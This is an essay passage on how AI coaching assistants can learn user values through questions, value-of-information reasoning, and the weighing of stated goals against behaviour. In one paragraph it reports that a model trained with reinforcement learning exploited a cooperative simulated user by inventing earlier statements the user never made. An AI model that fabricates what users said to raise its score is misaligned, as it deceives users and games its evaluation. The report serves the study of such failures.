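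A language model can base each question on the previous answer, as laddering requires. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) tested this by having four models interview simulated users about problems with software. The simulated users followed scripts in which they repeated an unhelpful answer if a question was generic and moved the conversation forward if it built on their own words.

The models properly ended 99.1% of 216 interviews, but obtained the scripted final answer in only 81.0%. They often stopped too early because they accepted a brief answer partway up the ladder as the underlying reason. One model sometimes reached the final answer by asking repetitive questions, which a scripted interviewee tolerates but which might drive away real users like John. Aithal and colleagues also use "value" to mean a concrete requirement for the software, which is easier to recognise than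 a personal value. Their results therefore show that models can follow a ladder, but not that they would find out what John cares about.

Some language-model coaches use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people express their own reasons for change. One is *Bloom*, a physical activity coaching app based on an earlier chatbot called GPTCoach. *Bloom* (2025) reports that participants described their experiences with GPTCoach as highly positive and personalised, a much warmer response than Chen's group received. But GPTCoach conducted the opening conversation of a coaching programme, when there was no missed workout to explain. People may be happy to discuss their motives when they sign up and still resent being asked about them after a lapse. Participants may also have liked the conversation as a whole but not the questions about their motives.

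The design of these coaches fits some of the advice from the focus groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that health experts interviewed for the project wanted a coach that, unlike a standard chatbot, helps people find their own way and doesn't give unsolicited advice. The developers achieved this style with a series of prompts to an existing model rather than by training a new one. The paper also reports that how the app represented its coach, Beebo, substantially changed the interaction, although Beebo could do no more than a generic chatbot. This supports Chen and colleagues' suspicion that people's reactions depend partly on who seems to be asking.

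Counsellors also do more than ask questions. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) compares human counsellors with a chatbot for people who are undecided about changing their diet. The human counsellors relied heavily on reflections, restating what the client had said, and asked more open questions as time went on. The chatbot combined reflections with affirmations and occasional summaries. With John, a counsellor might start with "You'd run if it weren't so miserable out there" and leave him to agree or explain, whereas Chen's chatbot went straight to its questions.

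An assistant could also suggest a value and let the user respond. Yun and colleagues found that participants appreciated seeing themselves from the outside when a model presented values it had inferred from their chats, but objected when it missed cultural nuances or relied on stereotypes. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which returns to this study, describes users as interpreting, accepting, revising or rejecting what the AI infers. Participants saw their profiles in a research interview, where nobody was urging them to exercise. The focus groups' complaints about sarcasm suggest that a remark about values is harder to accept when it follows a refusal.

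Health professionals seem to leave values until later. Diabetes experts told Chen that consultations seldom touch on patients' values and emotions, but that these may come up if a patient's habits don't change. One expert did not want a conversational AI to ask personal questions. If John's assistant followed this practice, it would suggest a home workout on the first wet evening, and ask what bothers him about the rain only if he kept turning down runs.

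## Deciding when a question is worth asking

John's assistant may spend weeks supporting the wrong plan if it waits until he has turned down several runs to ask why, but he may stop answering if it asks every time. Chen and colleagues treat effort as one side of a trade-off but don't say when a question is worth the effort. Decision theory has had a rule for this since the 1960s. The assistant should ask if the expected improvement in its decision, called the value of information, outweighs the burden of the question.

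### What John's answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to agents built on language models. In slightly simplified notation, it is

V = max E[U(a)]

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(y) − V

Here U(a) is how well an action a would serve the user, and E[U(a)] is its expected value given what the assistant knows. V is the expected value of the best action available now. V(y) is the same quantity after the user answers question q with y, and P(y) is the probability of that answer. The sum covers all possible answers. The assistant subtracts c, the penalty for asking a question, from VoI(q). It asks the question with the highest result if that is above zero, and otherwise it acts.

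Suppose John has skipped three runs and the assistant is planning his next week. Either he has come to dislike running or a deadline is in the way.

| Plan | He dislikes running (0.6) | Deadline (0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the runs | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Switch to swimming | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it should switch to swimming, which has an expected value of 6.4. If it asked and John's answer were perfectly reliable, the assistant could switch when he dislikes running and keep the runs when he has a deadline. The expected value would rise to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8, so the question is worth 2.4.

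Now suppose that his answer is right only 80% of the time, perhaps because a deadline is easier to admit to. The calculation has two parts:

- He says he dislikes running, and the assistant switches. This is true with probability 0.48 and false with probability 0.08, which contributes 0.48 × 8 + 0.08 × 4 = 4.16.
- He blames the deadline, and the assistant keeps the runs. This is true with probability 0.32 and false with probability 0.12, which contributes 0.32 × 10 + 0.12 × 0 = 3.2.

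The total is 7.36, so the question is worth 0.96. Making John's answers a fifth less reliable has cut the question's value by three-fifths. If he were right only two times in three, the question would be worth nothing, because the assistant could do no better than switch to swimming whatever he said.

The payoffs are the hardest numbers to get. To decide whether to ask, the assistant needs to estimate how good a week of swimming would be for John, which depends partly on the values it is trying to learn. It can average over several guesses about those values, but if the guesses are poor, its estimate of the question's worth will be poor too.

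### Letting a language model write the questions

The rule compares questions that have to come from somewhere else. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write them, a method they call generative active task elicitation. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to write an informative question that was easy to answer. It wrote three kinds of question: concrete examples for the user to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions.

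The researchers recruited 388 people for three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when that person thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses the person thought a website should accept. Participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or giving information another way, such as writing a paragraph about their preferences. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4's score was the probability it had given to each person's actual answer.

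Questions improved the predictions in all three tasks, though for email addresses only the concrete examples gave a statistically significant gain. On a measure that also rewarded speed, questions beat written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons. People generally found answering no more demanding than writing, and sometimes less. Li and colleagues also compared the judgements of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph, to check whether the conversation had changed people's preferences. They found no such effect.

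In the email task, the paragraphs participants wrote made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one that ended in .edu. Specific cases can reveal preferences that people omit from a general description. John's assistant might therefore learn more by asking "Would you go to the pool on a wet Tuesday after work?" than by asking him to describe his ideal week.

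The experiment compared methods over the same five minutes, so GPT-4 never had to decide whether another question was worth the person's time.

### Rewarding useful questions

A model that is only prompted to ask questions has to work out which ones are useful. Later methods train the model with a simulated user, usually a language model that has a hidden list of preferences. The model asks its questions and writes a response, and a program scores how well the response fits the list. Training then makes the model more likely to ask the kinds of questions that led to good responses. STaR-GATE (2024) and CollabLLM (2025) both reward questions for what they contribute later in the conversation. ReflectionDPO (2025) trains a model to ask whatever would help it imitate another model that has been given the user's preferences.

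An assistant that asks five questions and gets a single score at the end can't tell which questions helped. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CAPE, that avoids this problem by separating two jobs. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. With a new user, it then asks the question whose answer is most informative about the rest of the profile. If someone rejects a conversational tone, CAPE might next ask whether they want formal definitions.

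The test used medical, mathematical, common-sense and social problems, and the preferences were about how to explain the answer. On the scale below, a generic answer scores 0, and the answer a model gives when it knows the user's whole profile scores 100. The figures are averages over the four kinds of problem.

| Method | Questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small language model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25 |
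| CollabLLM | 5 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning with a score at the end | 5 | 69 |
| Assume the user is average | 0 | 76 |
| CAPE | 5 | 81 |

Assuming that every user was average worked better than having the model trained by reinforcement learning ask five questions. On the mathematical problems, that model asked every user the same questions, whatever they answered. Even CAPE's questions improved on the average profile by only about 5 points. An assistant that knows people in general well may gain little by asking about style. For John's skipped runs, population data could supply the 0.6 and the 0.4, but a reliable answer would still add 2.4.

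### From uncertainty to better decisions

CAPE chooses questions by information gain, which is how much they should reduce its uncertainty. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object that a question can score highly on this measure without helping with the task. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether John prefers the park or the river. Asking him would yield 1 bit of information, and asking whether he dislikes running or has a deadline would yield 0.97 bits. But if John always picks his own route, the first answer is worth nothing to the assistant, while the second is worth 2.4.

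The program REVOIR estimates the value of information directly. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It drafts questions, simulates the user's answers, and scores the best action it could take after each answer. In simulated cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained with ReflectionDPO satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only about one-eleventh as many questions.

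Dong and colleagues tested a similar method in games where the agent had to identify an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's illness, worth 10, and lost points for each question it asked. In an example with the same deduction per question in both games, the agent rightly kept asking for longer about the illness. Across all their tasks and deductions, the method matched or beat the best of several carefully tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the largest deduction, it averaged −0.96 points, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should do no worse on average than never asking, so the model had probably overestimated what it would learn. John's assistant could make the same mistake and ask too many questions.

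Sometimes the assistant can act first and let the user correct it. For example, it could switch John to swimming and tell him so. If he always objected when a deadline was the real reason, the plan would end up right either way, and he would need to object only 40% of the time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct it, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. But those users objected whenever an answer didn't address what they meant. If John objected only half the time when the plan was wrong, the expected value would fall from 8.8 to 7.6. In Berka's navigation study, some people let a wrong entry stand because correcting it was too much bother, so an assistant can't treat silence as agreement.

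### Stopping too early

Language models tend to ask too few questions when the choice is left to them. In *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), 21 models could ask up to five questions before answering, but asked only 1.42 on average. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. When Nguyen-Hien's group gave GPT-5.4-mini more room to reason, it asked very few questions and seemed to use the extra effort to compose its answer.

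*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why models stop asking questions too soon. The researchers removed facts from problems in logic, mathematics, biology and medicine, and let models request them one at a time. In the logic problems, models almost always noticed that something was missing, but when they needed two facts, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the right number helped only a little, because they often couldn't identify which facts they needed. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones may do better.

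Models that asked a poor first question but found a relevant fact with their second usually ended up with enough information almost as often as models that started well. In the medical problems, however, models that asked for the right facts in the wrong order were less likely to reach the right conclusion.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), simulated users had one to three hidden preferences on subjects such as medical care and personal finance. As the number of preferences rose, models generally took more turns and succeeded less often.

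A program that calculates the value of each question can still stop asking too early if it looks only one question ahead, as REVOIR does. Suppose John dislikes running, but the assistant needs to know both whether he minds the cold and whether he minds exercising alone before it can pick a better activity. Neither answer alone would change the plan, so the assistant would calculate that each question has no value and ask neither, even though asking both might help a lot.

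### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

Apart from the 2023 experiment with GPT-4, these results come almost entirely from simulated users. With simulated users, researchers can run thousands of conversations and compare each result with a known set of preferences, which nobody has for a real person.

Human annotators agreed with Nguyen-Hien's simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This is encouraging, but the test used ambiguous factual questions, where it is fairly clear whether an answer addresses what the user meant. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 play people with various backgrounds, it imitated human judgements well for articles and email addresses but not for stealing bread. The bread task is the closest of the three to a question about values, which is where a behaviour-support assistant would most need simulation to work.

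*PrefDisco* also used a language model to decide which preferences mattered to each simulated user. The model's choices matched the majority view of three human annotators in 61.5% of cases on a balanced set, where guessing would match about 50%. An assistant could therefore do well on a test like *PrefDisco* by finding preferences that a real person in the same situation wouldn't have.

A model can also learn to exploit the simulation. When Bose and colleagues used a cooperative simulated user that elaborated on its answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user went along with them. The researchers therefore switched to a simulated user that gave minimal answers, as *PrefDisco* does. John might neither accept the inventions nor keep his answers minimal. He could say "I never told you that" and trust the assistant less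 afterwards.

The larger problem is that these simulated users answer from a fixed profile and never tire of questions or delete the app. The tests can therefore measure how much an answer improves the response, but the researchers choose how heavily to penalise each question. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, Joko (2026) uses a language model to guide human workers as they write conversations over several sessions, based on their own preferences. The resulting 1,406 conversations reflect real people's tastes, but they can't show when an ordinary user would quit, because the workers were paid to write them.

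### Costs and benefits beyond one answer

In theory, free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the assistant can always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien's proof assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows, not the value of each action. A question about a missed run may break this assumption. If it makes John feel guilty, as some of Chen's focus-group participants said such a question would, he may enjoy his next run less or avoid the app.

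The assistant can also use an answer badly. In 29% of cases in *PrefDisco*, responses that models tried to personalise matched the user's preferences less well than generic ones. Personalising also made the models less accurate on mathematical problems.

How much a question burdens the user depends on what came before it and when it arrives. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that this simplifies the effort involved. John may not mind the first question of the week but resent the fourth. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) draws on research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. A question that hardly bothers John on Sunday afternoon could bother him much more in the middle of a meeting.

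Annoyance can also deprive John of the assistant's future help. Xuan and colleagues note that people often respond to repeated badly timed prompts by ignoring suggestions or switching them off, and that early mistakes may be especially harmful. Suppose all the assistant's future support is worth 100 to John, and one more question raises the chance that he deletes the app by one percentage point. That risk alone is an expected loss of 1, which is more than the 0.96 he would gain from an answer that is right 80% of the time.

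One answer can improve many decisions. If a question burdens John by 3 points, it isn't worth asking for a single week's plan, even if his answer is perfectly reliable. But if the same answer would improve four weekly plans by 2.4 points each, its total benefit is 9.6 points. The true figure is probably lower, because the assistant might learn some of the same information during those weeks without asking. An assistant that counts only the benefit to the next decision will ask too few questions about lasting matters, such as why John exercises.

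To get this benefit, the assistant has to store the answer in a form it can use later. Joko found that language models made better use of people's preferences from a short, partly structured list than from the full record of earlier conversations. The list also has to stay current. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests this with simulated users whose preferences can be established, become uncertain and then change over 10 to 14 sessions. If an assistant assumed John's answer would hold for a year but he changed his mind after a month, it would overestimate the answer's value and might keep sending him to the pool after he had gone back to running.

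## When a user's words and actions disagree

Asking users questions can lose most of its value when their answers are unreliable. People sometimes act irrationally, which is one reason to ask them what they value instead of relying on their behaviour, but the same irrationality can affect their answers. John may not know why he stayed at home, or he may tell the assistant what he thinks a coach wants to hear.

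A user doesn't understand themselves any better just because a chatbot asks the question, so conversation can produce the same unreliable answers that Chen and colleagues treat as a weakness of questionnaires.

### Good intentions and skipped runs

People often say they will do something and then don't. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews research on this, including a synthesis of ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. The average correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.53. That is high for psychology, and intentions predicted behaviour better than attitudes or personality did, but a correlation of 0.53 means that intentions account for only about 28% of the variation in what people do.

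The correlation may also overstate how much intentions affect behaviour, since people who already exercise tend to intend to exercise. Experiments that change people's intentions are a better test. In these, a medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations on average. That would put an average person ahead of about 64% of the people whose intentions nobody had tried to change.

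Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to act but don't. Psychologists call them inclined abstainers. John booked 18 runs and went on 6, so he was an inclined abstainer on at least 12 evenings.

The gap between what people intend and what they do is one of the better-supported findings in this area, and Jekauc and colleagues (2025) still describe it as significant and persistent. Its size varies, though. Conner and Norman (2022) report in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* that strong intentions predict behaviour better, last longer and are harder for other people to change. Sheeran and Webb regard stability over time as the best sign that someone will act on an intention. If John has named the same goal in January, February and March, the assistant has more reason to expect him to pursue it than if he had mentioned it once.

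Many reasons people fail to act have little to do with what they value. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young adults forgot an intended action after a delay of just five seconds, and 24% forgot when something divided their attention. People also miss brief opportunities or fail to prepare, as when John's running clothes are in the wash. So "I'll run on Tuesday" is an unreliable prediction, but this research doesn't show that John is wrong about what he wants.

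### Reasons people invent

Other research casts doubt on whether people know why they do things. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements, and that they explain themselves with whatever theory seems plausible. In one demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and about 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

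In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. About three times in four, participants didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that their real choice lacked. The researchers called this choice blindness.

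If John's assistant asks why he skipped a run, he might blame a deadline because deadlines are a common reason for skipping runs. He would still be right if the deadline was the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson allow for this, and they expect errors mainly when the real influence is hard to guess.

Johansson and Hall's group has replicated choice blindness with the taste of jam and with answers to moral and political questionnaires. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With that help, participants noticed the swap 80% of the time. This is encouraging for alignment dialogues because it suggests that skilful questions can improve people's access to their own decisions. But nobody has shown that a chatbot asking about a missed workout can do what the expert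 interviewer did.

There is less support for the broad claim that people lack insight into their judgements. Researchers have tested it by comparing the weight people say they give to different pieces of information with the weights inferred from their judgements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026; not the Chen at Delft) summarises the results as showing that people have partial self-insight, and that how much researchers find depends on how they measure it.

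Their own study shows that whether words and actions appear to agree can depend on how behaviour is measured. They analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, were to them, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour models that other participants considered strong in it. But they did not favour responses that scored higher on the textual features the researchers chose to represent that quality. Someone who looked only at those features would have concluded that people's words and actions disagreed.

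John's assistant could make the same mistake. If he says that exercise matters to him but the assistant counts only the steps his phone records, it will miss his swims because he leaves his phone in a locker, and he will seem not to mean what he says.

Specific statements were also more informative than general ones. People who wrote that they wanted shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings, but their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict this. "I don't want to exercise for more than half an hour" is probably a better guide to John's choices than "health is important to me". However, this evidence comes from opinions about chatbot answers, and people may have thought much harder about their health.

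### Answers meant to please

John can also know the truth and not say it. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. In a 2005 study of 81 women, Swann Adams and colleagues compared the women's reported physical activity with measurements of the energy they had used. Women who were more concerned with avoiding criticism overstated their activity more. A behaviour-support assistant asks about the kind of conduct that people like to make sound better than it was.

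Yun and colleagues cite research suggesting that interview chatbots can reduce social desirability bias, presumably because people care less about how they appear to a program. But people in Chen's focus groups heard judgement and sarcasm in an assistant's remarks. An assistant that sounds disappointed in its users may bring back the pressure to give socially acceptable answers.

### Preferences that take shape during the question

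So far, I have treated a preference as something John has and may fail to report. Some psychologists doubt that a preference always exists before someone asks about it. In a 1995 article, Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked influences the result.

The best-known evidence comes from experiments with lotteries. When offered a good chance of a small prize or a small chance of a large one, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that careless experiments had produced this reversal, but they found it in their own experiments too.

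It is harder to establish how often people really reverse themselves. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) calls choices and valuations apparently inconsistent when the share of people who choose the safer lottery differs from the share whose valuations favour it. But random error could produce some of that difference. If 80% of people prefer the safer lottery and they make more errors when stating prices than when choosing, the share measured from prices will be closer to 50%, even if nobody has changed their mind.

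John probably cared about his health before the assistant mentioned it, but he may well have formed his preference for three sessions a week over two only when the assistant brought it up. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being asked, notes that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions or may find several equally acceptable. If the assistant presses John to choose between Tuesday and Wednesday, it will get an answer, but it shouldn't store "Tuesday" as something he cares about.

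This view of preferences also counts against learning from behaviour, because a choice is another way of drawing out a preference. An app that lists the pool first may lead John to pick swimming, just as the row of stockings led shoppers to pick the last pair. If he had no preference beforehand, the assistant can't check his answer for accuracy. It can only ask again later in a different way and see whether he stands by it. An assistant that keeps steering his answers could also change what he wants.

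### An aspiration is not a forecast

Chen's group can reply that these findings concern different kinds of statement. If John says "I'll run on Tuesday" and then stays at home, his forecast was wrong, but he can still have the aim he describes when he says "I want to become someone who runs." If every lapse proved that people didn't want what they said they wanted, nobody could need help to act on their values.

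I think this reply successfully answers the research on intentions. Inclined abstainers, who intend to act but don't, are the natural users of a behaviour-support assistant, and they installed it because of that gap. An assistant that discounted their words because of the gap would give up on them just when they needed it.

The reply is a weaker answer to choice blindness and invented reasons. John can know that he wants to run and still be wrong about why he didn't. The assistant should therefore trust what he says about his goals more than his explanations for a lapse. It can sometimes test those explanations. If he blames deadlines but skips just as many runs in quiet weeks, he is probably mistaken.

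The reply also goes too far if it means that no behaviour can count against a stated aim. If a smoker says he wants to quit but turns down free help, feels no regret and is relieved when the programme closes, we have good reason to doubt him. The assistant can learn little from one skipped run, because many obstacles could explain it. Behaviour becomes better evidence as those obstacles disappear. If John has time, company and good weather and still never runs, fatigue and forgetfulness become less plausible explanations.

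### When a doctor or partner wants it more

Suppose John's doctor has told him to run for his blood pressure, and his partner asks every Sunday whether he has booked his runs. He tells the assistant that he wants to run three times a week, but he runs on 6 of the next 30 evenings.

John's skipped runs don't refute his stated goal of running, because the goal is an aspiration, not a forecast. But this would be true whether or not the goal was heartfelt, so it can't show that the goal is his own. Calling running his desired behaviour can't show this either, because he may sincerely believe that he wants what everyone around him expects.

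Sheeran and Webb report that intentions based on people's own beliefs about an action predict behaviour better than intentions based on social pressure. John is therefore somewhat more likely to skip a long series of runs if he took the goal from someone else. They also report that when a goal is part of how people want to see themselves and others notice it, they may feel that they have already become that kind of person and do less. Announcing that he is taking up running could give John some of the satisfaction of being a runner.

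But a goal that came from someone else can still be John's own. He may care about his health and trust his doctor to know how to protect it. He may care about his partner's peace of mind, in which case the value behind the goal is family, and a long walk together might serve it better. Or he may only want his doctor and partner to stop asking, in which case reminders from the assistant would add to the nagging.

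The assistant could ask questions that separate these cases. To test whether John cares about running itself, it could ask, "If your doctor said that swimming would work just as well, would you still want to run?" To test how much his motivation depends on approval, it could ask, "Would you want to do this if nobody ever found out?" His answers to these hypothetical questions may be unreliable, but the questions are better than asking whether he "really" wants to run, which invites him to say yes. The assistant should also record where the goal came from, so that it can revisit the running plan if the doctor's advice changes.

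### Weighing words against deeds

An assistant doesn't have to believe only one source. It can treat both as evidence, with the rule

P(values | actions, words) ∝ P(actions | values) · P(words | values) · P(values)

Here P(values) is how likely a set of values seemed before the assistant had any evidence about John. The other two terms on the right are how likely his actions and his words would be if he held those values. The rule requires actions and words to be independent given the values: once we know what John values, also knowing his actions doesn't help us predict what he would say.

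Suppose an assistant starts out thinking John is equally likely to want to run or not, and the record of his choices fits both possibilities equally well. This can easily happen, because different values can lead to the same choices. The record then leaves the assistant's belief that he wants to run at 0.5, so its conclusion depends on what he says. Suppose he would say "yes, I want to run" with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 if it isn't, since some people say yes to be agreeable. After a yes, the assistant's belief rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. If a leading question such as "You still want to run, don't you?" raises the 0.5 to 0.8, a yes raises the belief only to 0.53.

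| Question | Answer | Probability if he wants to run | Probability if he doesn't | Belief that he wants to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Leading | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Neutral | No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Leading | No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

With these numbers, a no is much more informative than a yes, because few people who wanted to run would deny it. The assistant learns most by asking a neutral question that leaves John free to say no.

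Skipping a run on a dry, free evening does count against John's answer. He would skip with probability 0.4 if he wanted to run and 0.9 if he didn't. The probability that he would skip one such run and also say yes to the neutral question is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 if he wants to run and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if he doesn't. The assistant's belief that he wants to run falls to 0.44, so the skipped run slightly outweighs his answer.

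The 0.9 and 0.5 are a model of the errors in what John says. The assistant can't get these numbers or the strength of his present bias from his log. If it set both numbers to 0.9, his answer would have no effect.

Independence is also a strong assumption. If John's partner is listening, her presence might lead him both to say that he wants to run and to book three runs, and the rule would count her influence twice. He might also work out what he wants by looking at his own record, so that his words only repeat what the assistant already has. In such cases the assistant needs P(words | actions, values), the probability of his words given both his actions and his values.

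Repeated answers cause a similar problem. If John said yes in four weekly check-ins and the assistant treated the answers as independent, its belief would rise to 0.91. But if he said yes the first time out of politeness, he probably did so the other three times too, so those answers add little evidence.

### What happens when people edit the inferences

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built and tested a system that combines choices with statements. In one experiment, 449 people chose between films, and in another, 450 people judged which of two responses to a moral dilemma was better. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three sentences about what it implied, such as that they loved emotional films or weren't interested in action. One group could confirm or remove each sentence, and another could change its strength.

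The program then looked for the preference weights θ that minimised

−ln P(choices | θ) + (μ/2) · ‖θ − s‖²

plus a term that kept all the weights small. The first part measures how badly the weights explain the person's choices. In the second part, s stands for the weights implied by the person's edits, so the program pays a penalty for departing from them. The number μ sets how much the edits count, and when μ = 0 the program ignores them.

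On the dilemmas, confirming or removing sentences made predictions of other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate, and changing their strength added 2.3 points. On films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, but confirming or removing sentences did not help. The edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more. John's words should therefore help an assistant most when it has seen few of his choices.

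In every condition, participants preferred the profiles that included their edits, even in the one where the edits hadn't improved the predictions. So John's approval of a summary of his values is weak evidence that the summary will predict what he does. The edits also weren't independent of the choices. Participants were responding to sentences that the program had derived from the choice they had just made, so some may only have been agreeing with themselves.

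The way μ is set is a deeper problem for behaviour support. Wojtowicz and colleagues picked the value that best predicted people's choices, which makes sense for films. If John's assistant set μ this way for his evenings, it would give weight to his words only to the extent that they predicted his behaviour. His wish to run would then count for little because he so often stays at home.

### Choices and written reasons in a Dutch consultation

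Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, giving people's words priority over their choices when the two conflicted. They used data from a public consultation in which 1,376 people advised the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and could write a reason for each policy they supported. Human annotators had already marked the values in these reasons, and the study used the five most common, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination.

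The researchers first ranked the five values for each person from choices alone. They linked every policy to the values it usually served, then added up the points of all the policies linked to each value. Next, they tried several ways of correcting the ranking with the person's reasons. They followed the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding. A value that influenced a choice should therefore appear in the person's explanation of it.

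Suppose John divides 100 points among three activities and writes beside the club run, "I'd miss the others."

| Activity | Points | Values at first | Values after his comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running alone | 10 | Health | Health |
| Running with his club | 60 | Health, friendship | Friendship |
| Swimming | 30 | Health, comfort | Health, comfort |

At first, health has 100 points, friendship 60 and comfort 30. John mentions friendship but not health in his comment, although health ranks higher, so the method stops counting the club run towards health. Health drops to 40 points and friendship moves to the top.

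This could be a real discovery about John. But he may have left health out because it seemed too obvious to mention, in which case the method has wrongly treated his silence as indifference.

To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. When the evaluators agreed, a combination of the corrections matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as the ranking from choices alone.

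That figure overstates the advantage of using people's written reasons. The annotators had linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so the choices-only method ranked it first whatever a participant chose, which made that method easy to beat. The evaluators had also read the written reasons, which favours methods that rely on them. They agreed in only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. Reasons alone did almost as well as reasons and choices together, so the study doesn't show that the choices added much.

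Liscio and colleagues also tested whether an AI system should question the people whose words and choices conflict most. They simulated this by training a language model to recognise values in participants' written reasons. In each round, the program picked 39 participants and received the annotators' labels for their reasons, as if the participants themselves had corrected it. Choosing the people with the largest conflicts worked no better than choosing people at random.

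One likely explanation is that the program often picked people who had written very little. A single short reason leaves most values tied, and a ranking full of ties looks very different from one based on 100 points. Conflict was also normal, with an average distance of 8 between a person's two rankings on a scale from 0 to 20.

The experiment was about improving one model for a whole population, so it doesn't rule out asking John about his own conflicts. But it suggests that the size of a conflict is a poor reason to ask. If the assistant asked about every mismatch, it would be questioning him most evenings.

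Liscio and colleagues distinguish two causes of conflict that call for different conversations. If the system has misread what someone wrote, it should ask for a correction. Otherwise, it can invite them to reflect and perhaps revise their choice or their reasons. With John, the assistant should check that it has understood him before it points out that his actions don't match his words.

### Which source should prevail

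If the assistant only has to predict John's next choice, his past choices are slightly more useful than what he says he wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones. An agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%, and one with no information about the person predicted 65%. Two well-selected earlier choices were enough to predict as accurately as the instructions did.

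People mostly had trouble putting their preferences into words. When a language model wrote the instructions from a person's choices, an agent that followed them predicted 73% of that person's choices. People also couldn't reliably tell which method suited them. When one agent was better, they picked it 56% of the time, which is not clearly different from chance. Letting John choose on a settings page whether the assistant goes by his words or his log may therefore not help him much.

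Ellis and Huang measured success by what people chose next. By that standard, an assistant does well if it correctly predicts that John will stay on the sofa. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when present bias makes their choices differ from what they say, as it often does in behaviour support. Lotteries also involve little that people aspire to.

In one study, agents were given both a user's written instructions and a log of the user's behaviour. When the two led to different predictions, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for one built on GPT-5.4. If a designer doesn't specify how to weigh the two sources, the model will still resolve conflicts between them in some way, and that may change when the developer switches models.

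Suppose John has said that he wants to run and has then skipped three runs. The main rules lead to different responses.

| Rule | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words prevail | Keeps the runs in his plan | It can mistake a polite answer for a lasting goal |
| Actions prevail | Drops the runs | It abandons the goal he wanted help with |
| Weigh both | Becomes less sure that he wants to run | Someone has to estimate how often each source is wrong |
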